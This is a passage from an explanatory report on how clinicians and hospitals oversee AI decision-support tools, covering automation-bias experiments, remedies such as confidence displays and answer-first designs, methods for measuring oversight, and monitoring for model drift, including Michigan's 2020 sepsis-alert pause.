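Their eye movements suggest that this comparison was their main check. Physicians' eyes settled on the AI screen about 960 times in unsafe scenarios and 700 times in safe ones. They didn't look back at the patient, the monitor or the chart any more often after unsafe advice, perhaps because they had just examined the patient. Comparing doses works when the recommended dose is very different from their own. If it were only somewhat too high, they might have to return to the patient to find out which dose was wrong.

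Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced ones' from 82% to 46%. These errors may have been harder to notice than extreme doses, which look strange before anyone checks them, because a wrong rating is still one of a few ordinary ratings. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that this explains the gap, but how plausible an error looks could easily matter more than a few seconds more or less to decide.

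### Wrong advice from language models

Language models' errors may be especially plausible, because the models can present a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial designed to compare physicians who received some erroneous recommendations with physicians who received only correct ones. All the physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a leading language model showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong.

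Experiments like these are slower-paced than a resuscitation or a cockpit warning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that gave 50 physicians an hour for up to six written cases. Those with a language model took 519 seconds per case and scored 76%, while those without one took 565 seconds and scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it seem to have made too little use of good advice. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. We also can't infer what someone would do in 20 seconds from decisions that took about nine minutes.

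Researchers have started to test advice that arrives while physicians are still gathering information and forming hypotheses. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of over-reliance on a voice-based system that gave such advice. Anchoring would predict this, since a suggestion that arrives early enough can become the physician's first answer. However, a primary care consultation leaves much more time to reconsider than an emergency does.

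### What explanations cost

An explanation might help an operator find the flaw in a wrong output, but only if the operator has time to read it. In the intensive care experiment, four kinds of explanation accompanied every recommendation. Physicians fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference too small to be clear with 19 physicians. The shortest average fixation on anything in the room lasted 0.135 seconds, so 94 fixations would take at least about 13 seconds. That is nearly all of the 15 seconds available for checking in the earlier example of a 40-second time budget.

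The physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings didn't match how much they had looked at each explanation. A hospital that chooses explanations by asking staff which they like may therefore pick ones that staff don't use.

In the alien experiment, every recommendation came with a one-line reason that participants could easily verify. Participants under time pressure who saw the recommendation first still accepted 59% of the flawed ones. The experiment had no condition without reasons, so the reasons may have helped somewhat, but they clearly weren't enough to stop people from accepting wrong recommendations. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

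### Confidence displays

A coloured confidence signal takes perhaps a second to read and can show an operator which outputs are worth checking for longer, so they can move quickly through the rest. By the earlier calculation, 15 extra seconds are worth eight times as much when 40% of outputs are wrong as when 5% are. The danger is that wrong outputs marked as high-confidence would get the least scrutiny.

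A model's confidence signal helps only if professionals notice it and act on it. In the one test under real working conditions, Swedish dispatchers choosing between waiting patients followed the model's low-confidence recommendations almost as often as its high-confidence ones.

A clearer signal might work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) evaluated one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases. Lahore University of Management Sciences, which ran the trial, says the nudge gives physicians the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Even if the colours help physicians reading cases at a desk, they would still need to be tested with dispatchers or trauma teams.

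### Asking for an answer first

Cognitive forcing has the best experimental support of these remedies under time pressure, but it slows people down. In the alien experiment, making hurried people answer before they saw the AI's recommendation was associated with over-reliance of 44% instead of 59%, and added 14 seconds per puzzle. Without timers, it added only three seconds. Seeing the advice first seems to save more time when people are in a hurry, so making them answer first adds more time in the situations where over-reliance is worst.

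The extra time made little difference to accuracy, with average scores of 76% and 74%. In 20 minutes, a hurried participant who saw the advice first could finish about 29 puzzles and score the equivalent of 22 correct answers. One who had to answer first could finish about 22 and score the equivalent of 17. A department with a queue of minor cases might reasonably prefer the faster arrangement, but a team with a single critically ill patient doesn't need to handle more cases and might willingly take an extra 14 seconds to avoid one bad error.

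The benefit of answering first also depended on the person. Among the half of participants who over-relied most, it raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. The other half took longer and showed no clear gain in accuracy on hard puzzles. People's habits were fairly stable, so software could in principle learn who over-relies and ask only them to answer first, and only on difficult cases. Swaroop and colleagues found this pattern by exploring their data afterwards, so a new experiment would need to confirm it.

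Professionals may react differently. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), participants reading X-rays saw the AI's findings either with the image or after giving their own diagnosis. Swaroop and colleagues report that the two arrangements took about the same time, and that experts may pay less attention to advice once they have put effort into their own answer. Requiring them to answer first could then replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

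Asking clinicians to form their own judgment before seeing the model's output also doesn't suit every kind of output. A physician can estimate a dose before seeing a recommendation, but a nurse can't assess a patient's deterioration before an alert if the alert is what first brings it to her attention. She could still examine the patient before opening the model's score or explanation.

In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (2025), Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza propose another kind of friction, in which clinicians must choose between two competing diagnoses, each with a supporting argument. They were still collecting data at the time. Reading two arguments takes longer than reading one, so this approach seems better suited to a difficult diagnosis on a ward than to a resuscitation.

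### Training

Training is attractive because it takes no time during an emergency, but general knowledge or experience doesn't seem to be enough. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists still misread more than half the mammograms. In the intensive care experiment, two junior physicians decided to stop an unsafe recommendation, but the nurse talked them out of it. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the technology's benefits, limits and legal position could have prevented this, but they didn't test one.

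Overestimating a model's accuracy can also make people more likely to accept its wrong outputs. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that their model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure. In the cases that followed, only 58% of the predictions shown were right. They did this deliberately to encourage anchoring, but a hospital could do the same by accident if it trains staff with accuracy figures from another hospital's patients.

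Practice on a model's actual mistakes, especially the plausible ones, seems more promising. A nurse who knows that a score often misses bleeding in patients on a drug that slows the pulse has something specific to check and can do it in a few seconds. Testing this approach would require giving trained and untrained nurses the same wrong outputs with the same short time limit, which none of these experiments did.

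## Which methods are used to study oversight, and what can each show?

To measure whether people catch a model's errors, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong. They can plant errors in an experiment but not in real patient care or on a passenger flight, where they have to wait for errors to happen and identify them afterwards. Most methods therefore lack either known errors or realistic conditions.

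### Two teams with the same override rate

The override rate, the share of outputs that operators decide against, is the easiest thing to count. In a hypothetical example, two teams each receive 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and each team overrides 50.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 45 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Sound outputs overridden | 5 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
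| Over-reliance (wrong outputs accepted) | 55% | 95% |
| Under-reliance (sound outputs rejected) | 0.6% | 5% |

If overriding a wrong output always corrects the mistake and overriding a sound one always causes a mistake, Team A ends up with 60 mistakes and Team B with 140. Accepting every output would have led to 100, so Team B's patients would be better off if nobody checked the outputs. Team B overrides 5% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the sound ones, as it would if it picked outputs at random.

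Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem in signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". Here the thing to detect is a wrong output. H is the share of wrong outputs that the operator overrides, and F is the share of sound outputs that she overrides:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

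response bias c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. A d′ of 0 means the operator can't tell wrong outputs from sound ones. A positive c means the operator is reluctant to override. Team A has a d′ of 2.4 and a c of 1.3, while Team B has a d′ of 0 and a c of 1.6. Both teams are reluctant to override, but only Team A can tell wrong outputs from sound ones.

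The formulas can't be used when someone catches every error or none, because z is then infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard fix of adding 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors. In the intensive care simulation, each physician saw only two unsafe recommendations. With this fix, a physician who stopped both gets a hit rate of 83% and one who stopped neither gets 17%, so two errors per person are far too few to rank individuals.

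Response bias isn't necessarily a fault. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people online whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time had no clear effect on accuracy, but they made participants more willing to say the theme was present. Benk and Miller consider this a hidden danger, but participants without AI help were very reluctant to say yes, so some shift towards yes may have done no harm. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates that when the AI is more accurate than the person, a general willingness to accept its advice improves results.

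### Time, workload and awareness

Response time is the time between an output appearing and the operator acting. A short response time can mean quick treatment or a reflexive dismissal, and an alert that nobody answers has no response time. If nurses answer 60 of 100 alerts in a median of two minutes and never answer the other 40, reporting only the median omits the main problem, which is the 40 unanswered alerts.

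Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. Researchers often average the six ratings, which can hide extreme time pressure in a task that needs little physical effort.

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. To measure it with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screens and ask participants questions such as which aircraft are climbing. The answers are harder to fake than a self-rating, but the method is limited to simulations because real emergencies can't be paused.

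Patient and flight outcomes matter most. Hospitals can count deaths or measure how long patients wait for antibiotics. Airline accidents are so rare that aviation researchers usually rely on substitutes, such as how close two aircraft came to each other or how soon the pilot began to climb.

### Interviews, observation and timed cases

Observers watch people work and note who does what, and interviewers ask them why. Elish and Watkins used these methods to learn how Duke's nurses chose their words when they phoned physicians, which few researchers would have thought to ask about in a questionnaire. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that people can only detect a problem if the relevant cues reach them in time. Observers can find obstacles to this, such as a screen that faces the wrong way, in only a few shifts.

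These methods don't produce a catch rate, and people are not always good at predicting what they will need. Before building their trauma displays, Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed physicians at one children's hospital, and 19 of 79 replied. Seventeen wanted the display to recommend treatments, and only three wanted information about how the model was developed. But in the later experiment, some of the physicians who ignored the recommendations complained that nobody had told them how the system was trained. The two groups were different people, but physicians may also think of questions when they use a tool that they wouldn't think of when imagining it.

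In a timed vignette, participants have a limited time to decide what to do about a short written, spoken or filmed case. Researchers can give everyone the same cases and recruit busy specialists online. They record what participants answer, when they answer, and whether they change their minds after seeing the advice.

The results depend heavily on how researchers choose the cases. Mastrianni and colleagues used risk models to find 28 borderline cases in five years of hospital records. A surgeon and an emergency physician then judged separately whether each child had needed blood. The researchers dropped the four cases on which the two disagreed and used 12 of the remaining 24. Scoring answers requires something like this, but it removes some of the hardest cases, for which a team might most want help. For neurosurgery, the researchers based the right answer on whether the child had received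 it, so an unnecessary operation would have counted as right.

An experiment must also include wrong outputs to reveal over-reliance. Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust*, showed 47 critical care physicians three cases with predictions of a bloodstream infection. Every prediction was accurate, so a physician who agreed without thinking would have been right every time. The version of the display made no difference to how often physicians agreed, but those who found the information more relevant reported more trust in a questionnaire. Agreement was a very coarse measure with only three cases per physician, and reported trust isn't evidence that anyone would act differently.

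### Simulation, eye-tracking and thinking aloud

A full simulation adds a room, equipment and other people. In Festor and colleagues' mock intensive care unit, the same researcher always played the nurse and gave scripted replies, so every physician faced the same situation.

The simulation still left out some ordinary ways of catching an error. Physicians made a single decision about each patient and never saw the effect of a dose, so they couldn't notice a mistake the way Klein's fire officer did when he ordered his crew out because the water wasn't working as it should. They also had to prescribe exact doses, whereas they would usually set a target and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it.

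Eye-tracking glasses record what people look at. Nagendran and colleagues used glasses with one camera facing the room and two facing the pupils. Printed codes around the room helped software identify each object. Only 19 of the 38 physicians had usable recordings. Six of those 19 were senior, compared with just over half of all 38.

Physicians looked at the vital signs monitor 12.5 times as much as chance would predict, after adjustment for how much of the view each object filled. They looked at the mannequin 1.3 times as much, which was not clearly more than chance. This may be because a mannequin has so little to see. A simulation could test whether physicians notice a dialysis catheter, as Hart did, only if its designers thought to put one on the mannequin.

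Think-aloud studies, in which participants say what they are thinking as they work, can show how people interpret what they see, which eye-tracking can't. Rahdari and colleagues gave clinicians a case, then the tasks one by one, and sometimes a set of possible answers at the end, so they could hear the reasoning develop. Nagendran and colleagues warn that talking changes how people approach a task and adds to their mental load. Thinking aloud is also hardly possible during a 15-second decision.

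Even in a good simulation, the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Festor and colleagues measured the AI's influence much as the pathology researchers measured reliance, from 0 for ignoring its dose to 1 for copying it. Suppose one physician starts at 0.10, the AI recommends 0.14, and she chooses 0.11. Another starts at 0.10, the AI recommends 0.50, and he chooses 0.20. The influence is 0.25 in both cases, but the second physician has doubled the dose. In the experiment, influence didn't differ clearly between safe and unsafe recommendations, although physicians stopped the unsafe ones far more often. A researcher who measured only influence might have concluded that physicians hadn't noticed which recommendations were unsafe.

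### System logs and silent trials

Software logs can record when each output appeared, who opened it and what they clicked. They cover thousands of real decisions without an observer in the room. They provide override rates and response times, but they don't show which outputs were wrong. They also miss any check made away from the computer. A nurse who examines a patient before dismissing an alert may leave the same record as one who dismisses it without examining the patient.

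Logs can also make an alert look more useful than it is. In Copenhagen, dispatchers seemed to respond promptly to alerts, but they recognised cardiac arrests almost as fast when the software hid the alert.

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the model runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its outputs. *The silent trial* describes a test of a model that predicts whether a baby's swollen kidney is obstructed. The model had an AUC of 0.90 during development but 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The babies' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all changed since development. After the developers dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91. The silent trial revealed the failure before clinicians used the model to treat babies.

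*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical accuracy, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians found in the patients, and the papers included relatively little about how staff would use the tool. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes the lack of guidance on silent trials as concerning. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* concludes that methods for these trials are not yet standardised.

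A silent trial can't measure oversight because staff don't see the model's outputs. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* notes that hiding the outputs in a British evaluation removed the risk of automation bias. This also meant that the evaluation couldn't observe automation bias. A silent trial can show how often the model is wrong in service, and how often staff had already spotted the problem by the time an alert would have appeared.

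### Early live evaluation under DECIDE-AI

Next, a few clinicians can use the tool with real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out what such a study should report. The guideline, DECIDE-AI, came from a consensus process involving 151 experts in 18 countries. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that apply to most research.

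Several of the items concern oversight directly. Researchers should describe how they trained the users, when in the workflow the output appeared and who made the final decision. They should report how often users agreed with the system, why users departed from it and whether it changed users' minds. They should also report errors, harm, ease of use and how users' performance changed with experience.

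A comparison group is optional because these studies are usually too small to show whether a tool works. Developers may change the tool during the study, which would make the results of a large trial hard to interpret but is reasonable while they are still fixing problems. The experts left out users' trust because they knew of no accepted way to measure it in clinical AI, though they agreed that it affects how people use a system.

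A study can follow the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline and still be poor. For example, a researcher who never looked at learning curves can satisfy the item on them by saying so and explaining why. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, scored 19 studies and found that they reported 30% of the AI-specific items, compared with 85% of the general ones. The scoring is a bit unfair to the studies, because nine were published before the guideline and several seem to test an algorithm's accuracy rather than how people use it.

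Studies of urgent care are even scarcer. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found six eligible studies among 5,987 search results.

### Before-and-after studies and randomised trials

A before-and-after study, like the one in New Jersey, may be the only option once a hospital has switched the software on everywhere. Researchers can make other explanations for a change less likely by following the figures over many months, which would reveal an existing trend, or by introducing the software at different hospitals at different times.

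In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the outputs. The Copenhagen researchers randomised individual calls, which made the two groups of calls very similar. But the same dispatchers handled both kinds, so anything they learned from the alerts could have improved their work without them. Randomising whole wards, as in the CONCERN trial, largely avoids this. The drawback is that patients on one ward share staff and routines, so each additional patient provides less new information. The number of patients needed rises by a factor of

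1 + (patients per ward − 1) × correlation,

where the correlation measures how alike the outcomes of patients on the same ward are. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.02, the trial needs about three times as many patients.

Han, Acosta and colleagues reviewed 86 trials in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* and found that 81% had positive main results. That figure may overstate the benefit to patients, because researchers are more likely to publish successful trials and a trial's main result may not be something patients would notice. *AI as an intervention* argues that evaluations should measure safety and the outcomes that matter to patients.

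Even a large, careful trial tests the model and its operators together. If deaths fall, the staff may have caught the model's errors, or the model may have been accurate enough that they only had to agree with it. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, asks researchers to describe how people interacted with the system and to analyse its errors. That information would help distinguish between the two explanations.

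### Why a result may not carry over to live work

Experimenters use many wrong outputs because they need enough of them to analyse. In the intensive care simulation, the rates at which physicians stopped unsafe and safe recommendations (83% and 29%) correspond to a d′ of about 1.5. How readily a physician should override depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does:

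threshold = (sound outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (harm of rejecting a sound output ÷ harm of accepting a wrong one).

Suppose that 1% of recommendations are unsafe in service, and that accepting an unsafe one does 50 times as much harm as rejecting a safe one. The threshold is then 99 ÷ 50, or about 2, so a physician should override when what she sees is at least twice as likely with an unsafe recommendation as with a safe one. Under the standard bell-curve model, physicians with the same d′ would do the least harm by stopping about 62% of unsafe recommendations and 11% of safe ones. The 83% therefore doesn't predict what physicians would do on a real ward, and a lower catch rate there wouldn't prove that they had become careless.

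Alerts in an experiment can also be more accurate than those in practice. Most real sepsis alerts are false, so an experiment in which three quarters of the alerts were correct would probably underestimate how often staff ignore real ones.

Participants may also be looking for errors, especially after a warning like the one in the trauma experiment. Festor and colleagues told physicians that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients, though they also built some trust by making the first recommendation a safe one. Honest instructions are good practice, but a nurse on a night shift doesn't get such a warning before each alert.

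Leaving colleagues out of a study could bias its results in either direction, since a colleague might point out the error or persuade the operator to accept it. The lack of real consequences is just as hard to correct for, because people may take more care when a life is at stake but may also, as some of the trauma physicians feared, find it harder to override the software.

Live studies avoid most of these problems, but serious errors are rare. Researchers need roughly 100 errors to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share that operators catch. If one output in 1,000 is dangerously wrong and a department gets 20 outputs a day, collecting 100 errors takes almost 14 years. Simulations will therefore remain necessary even for tools in wide use.

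### Should researchers stop measuring reliance?

Sivaraman and colleagues object to judging a tool mainly by whether clinicians accept its output. They call this habit a "trap", an acronym for trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task. Most experiments of this kind are designed as if the person and the model were doing the same task, so they miss other uses, such as showing an explanation to a colleague to justify a decision. Sivaraman and colleagues also warn against applying results from AI in one role to AI in another, for example from a second opinion on an X-ray to a bedside alert.

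In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently. Most of the evidence came from reading images and other diagnostic tests, with less from triage.

But counting how often people accept a system's wrong advice makes most sense in emergencies, where a team either gives blood or doesn't and a pilot either climbs or descends. Sivaraman and colleagues themselves agree that well-judged trust is essential when people's survival depends on an opaque or error-prone system, and they want more realistic experiments rather than an end to reliance measures. For instance, they suggest having radiologists write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient.

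There is also a legal reason to keep counting the errors that human reviewers catch. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, rather than a formality. Nobody can tell whether a check meets that definition without knowing what it catches. A sensible study would count caught errors and wrongly rejected outputs, and record what clinicians did next and how the patients fared.

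### Testing a new tool from observation to trial

Suppose a hospital group wants to introduce software that recommends whether to give an injured adult blood. Researchers could start by watching about 40 resuscitations, including some at night, to find out when teams decide and who speaks up. If most teams decide within two minutes and the software needs five minutes of data, the developers should redesign it before running an experiment.

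The silent trial should come next, before the vignette experiments, even though it involves real patients. Researchers can then use the model's actual mistakes in later experiments instead of inventing implausible ones. After the trial, physicians who haven't seen the model's outputs would judge which patients had needed blood. If teams had usually acted before a correct recommendation was ready, the project should stop at this stage.

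Researchers can then use vignettes to compare several displays cheaply, and test the best one in a simulation with whole teams who don't know how often the software is wrong. If 24 teams each work through ten cases, one of which includes a wrong recommendation, the researchers get 24 chances to see an error caught. The margin of error on the catch rate could be as large as 20 percentage points either way, so the simulation can expose a very poor check but can't show which of two decent ones is better.

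The next step would be to study the software's use with a few dozen real patients at one hospital, with an independent senior physician present who could stop the study. Staff would record the reason for each override with one click, and the researchers would report the results using the DECIDE-AI guideline. The developers could still fix problems at this stage, but they would have to leave the software unchanged for the final trial.

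That trial would randomise hospitals and run the software in the comparison group without showing clinicians its output, so that researchers know what it would have recommended there. The main outcomes would be deaths and unnecessary transfusions. To measure oversight, independent physicians would also review every override and a random sample of accepted recommendations. For example, if teams override 100 of 2,000 recommendations, the reviewers might find that 60 of the 100 overridden recommendations were wrong. If they also check 190 of the 1,900 accepted recommendations and find 9 wrong, that suggests about 90 of the 1,900 were wrong. The teams would then have caught roughly 60 of 150 errors, or 40%. Reviewers who checked only the overrides would miss the roughly 90 wrong recommendations that the teams accepted.

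## Who checks the model between emergencies?

Physicians stop reviewing a model's recommendations when its trial ends, but the hospital may use the model for years. During that time it can get worse without any single output looking strange. A nurse who gets a false alert can't tell whether it is within the expected error rate or an early sign that false alerts are becoming more common. Somebody has to tally hundreds of cases to find out, and nobody can do that during an emergency.

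### Faults that one case can't reveal

A model's accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the model, which is called drift. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) lists possible causes, including changes in patients, clinical practice, devices and data from other systems. Suppose a hospital buys a laboratory analyser that gives slightly higher readings than the old one. Every tested patient moves a little closer to the alert threshold, and alerts rise by perhaps a tenth. Each reading looks ordinary, so no nurse could discover the problem from one patient.

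Missing data can be hard to spot. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (2024) lists lost data connections among the problems to plan for after launch. If blood results stop reaching the model and the software fills the gap with normal values, very sick patients may get low scores, and a nurse who sees no alert has no reason to suspect a broken connection.

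Errors can also be concentrated in one group. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) warns that a system may stay accurate overall while getting worse for one hospital, device generation or patient group. Suppose 1,000 patients deteriorate in a year and a model flags 80% of them. Then its sensitivity falls to 40% among the 50 who are on dialysis. Overall sensitivity becomes

(0.80 × 950 + 0.40 × 50) ÷ 1,000 = 78%.

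A fall of two points looks like ordinary variation. Counting dialysis patients separately would probably expose the problem within a few months.

Models that keep learning after launch need even more checking. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022) point out in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* that copies of the same model at different hospitals learn from different patients. Two hospitals could therefore buy the same model and eventually get different outputs for identical data. A physician who works at both would have to learn two sets of likely mistakes, and a good test result at one hospital would be weak evidence of how the model performs at the other.

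### Michigan's sepsis alerts in April 2020

When COVID-19 arrived, the University of Michigan was using Epic's sepsis model with an alert threshold of 6 on a scale of 0 to 100. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, it paused the alerts because nurses had reported too many. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, as saying that the levels "felt untenable". The hospital's clinical AI governing committee made the decision, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*.

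*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
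| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fourth, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that can't fully explain the change. Even if none of the 3,525 patients no longer in the count would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would equal only 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The other 410 alerts a day probably came from newly admitted patients, who were either very ill or had COVID-19 symptoms that the model scored as sepsis.

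A week after the first case, the number of alerts was still normal, but the share of patients with an alert had started to rise. A hospital that tracked only the number of alerts would have noticed the change about a week later.

Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, so DHInsights goes too far in blaming the shutdown on false alerts. But even a correct alert is of little use to a nurse who has no time to respond, and the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases at the same hospital before the pandemic. Pausing it was probably reasonable, though these figures don't show whether the pause helped or harmed patients.

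### Who can change what

Michigan had a committee ready to act, but Agyei (2026) argues in *Beyond the algorithm* that responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI is often unclear. The American Medical Association is trying to divide it up with a new brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

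*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) proposes a hospital committee, drawn from several professions, that assigns an accountable owner to each model. Under a British checklist described in *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026), the hospital's existing management decides whether to launch, and unresolved disagreements go to the hospital's clinical safety or digital governance group. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving named people the power to pause a tool. A hospital could combine these ideas.

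| Task | Who does the work | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Review overrides and missed cases | Nurses and physicians, away from their shifts | Clinical lead for the service |
| Track alert rates and accuracy | Data analysts | AI committee, which sets the limits for action |
| Change the threshold | Analysts estimate the effect | AI committee, with the heads of the wards that respond |
| Suspend the model | Any member of staff can ask | A named person on call, then the committee |
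| Retrain staff | Clinical educators | Heads of department |

Reviewing overrides can show that the model was right. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (2022) describes 134 pieces of feedback on alerts about acute kidney injury, in which staff called 37 alerts false. Of those 37 patients, 20 had since gone home with a coded diagnosis, and 4 of the 20 (20%) did have the condition. That is about twice the rate among all the hospital's patients, though 20 cases are too few for a reliable figure. To find cases the model missed, reviewers have to start from the patients instead, for example by checking whether the model flagged each person who had a cardiac arrest.

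Analysts can track alert rates with a control chart, a method from factories that *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) applies to medical models. The chart plots a count over time with limits for ordinary variation. Suppose a hospital averages 40 alerts a day. If alerts occur independently, a common upper limit is

40 + 3 × √40 ≈ 59.

A 43% rise in alerts, as in the pandemic, would mean about 57 a day, which is still within the daily limit. But the weekly total would be 400, above the expected 280 and the weekly limit of about 330. Real alerts come in clusters, so the limits should be wider, but weekly totals would still reveal a lasting rise better than daily counts.

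Accuracy takes longer to check because the outcome has to happen first. A model that predicts 30-day survival can't be scored for a month, so the same paper suggests also testing how well it predicts five-day survival. Hospitals should decide in advance what result would make them act, as *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* (2026) recommends. But *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026) concludes that researchers still need to clarify which measures should trigger action.

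Raising the threshold is a quick way to reduce the number of alerts, but it doesn't repair a model that can no longer tell sick patients from stable ones. The hospital usually needs the developer to do that. If the committee suspends the model, it has to tell the wards immediately, because a nurse who sees no alerts can't tell whether the model is off or all the patients are stable. Nurses also need a substitute, such as NEWS calculated by hand.

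Retraining should cover the mistakes that reviewers have found. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had received 20 hours of general AI training.

### When a correct warning counts as false

If staff respond to a correct alert and prevent the event, the record shows an alert with no event, just as it would after a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Physicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

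Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate if nobody responded. It misses 10 others.

| | No response | Staff prevent 20 events | Staff prevent 40 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 83% | 75% | 50% |

The model is equally good in all three columns, but it looks worst in the one where patients do best. A committee that read only the last two rows might switch off a model that was saving lives.

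Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction that amounts to adding the prevented events back in:

positive predictive value = (flagged patients who deteriorated + events prevented) ÷ patients flagged.

In the middle column, this gives (30 + 20) ÷ 100 = 50%, the right answer. The 20 is hard to determine. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the increase in treatment since launch and the effect of that treatment. If 40 more patients per 1,000 now receive it, and it prevents deterioration in half of them, the alerts have prevented 20 events.

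The correction worked well in simulations. Without it, the apparent positive predictive value was about 65% too low when the share of patients treated had risen by 16 percentage points. But the correction requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get when sicker patients receive more treatment. It also applies only to models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it wouldn't work for Duke's deterioration model, which updates every 20 minutes.

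Hiding the alerts for randomly chosen patients would give a more direct answer, but Ansari and colleagues object that this could put those patients at risk once staff depend on the alerts. Tracking death rates is also inconclusive, because deaths may stay the same because the model is poor, staff ignore it or no treatment works.

A simpler check is to read the charts of the 70 apparent false alarms in the middle column. If staff gave no extra treatment in 45 of those cases and the patient stayed well, those 45 were probably false. The other 25 could be false alarms or successes, so the actual positive predictive value is between 30% and 55%. That range is wide, but it keeps the committee from assuming that all 70 alarms were false or that all 70 saved a life.

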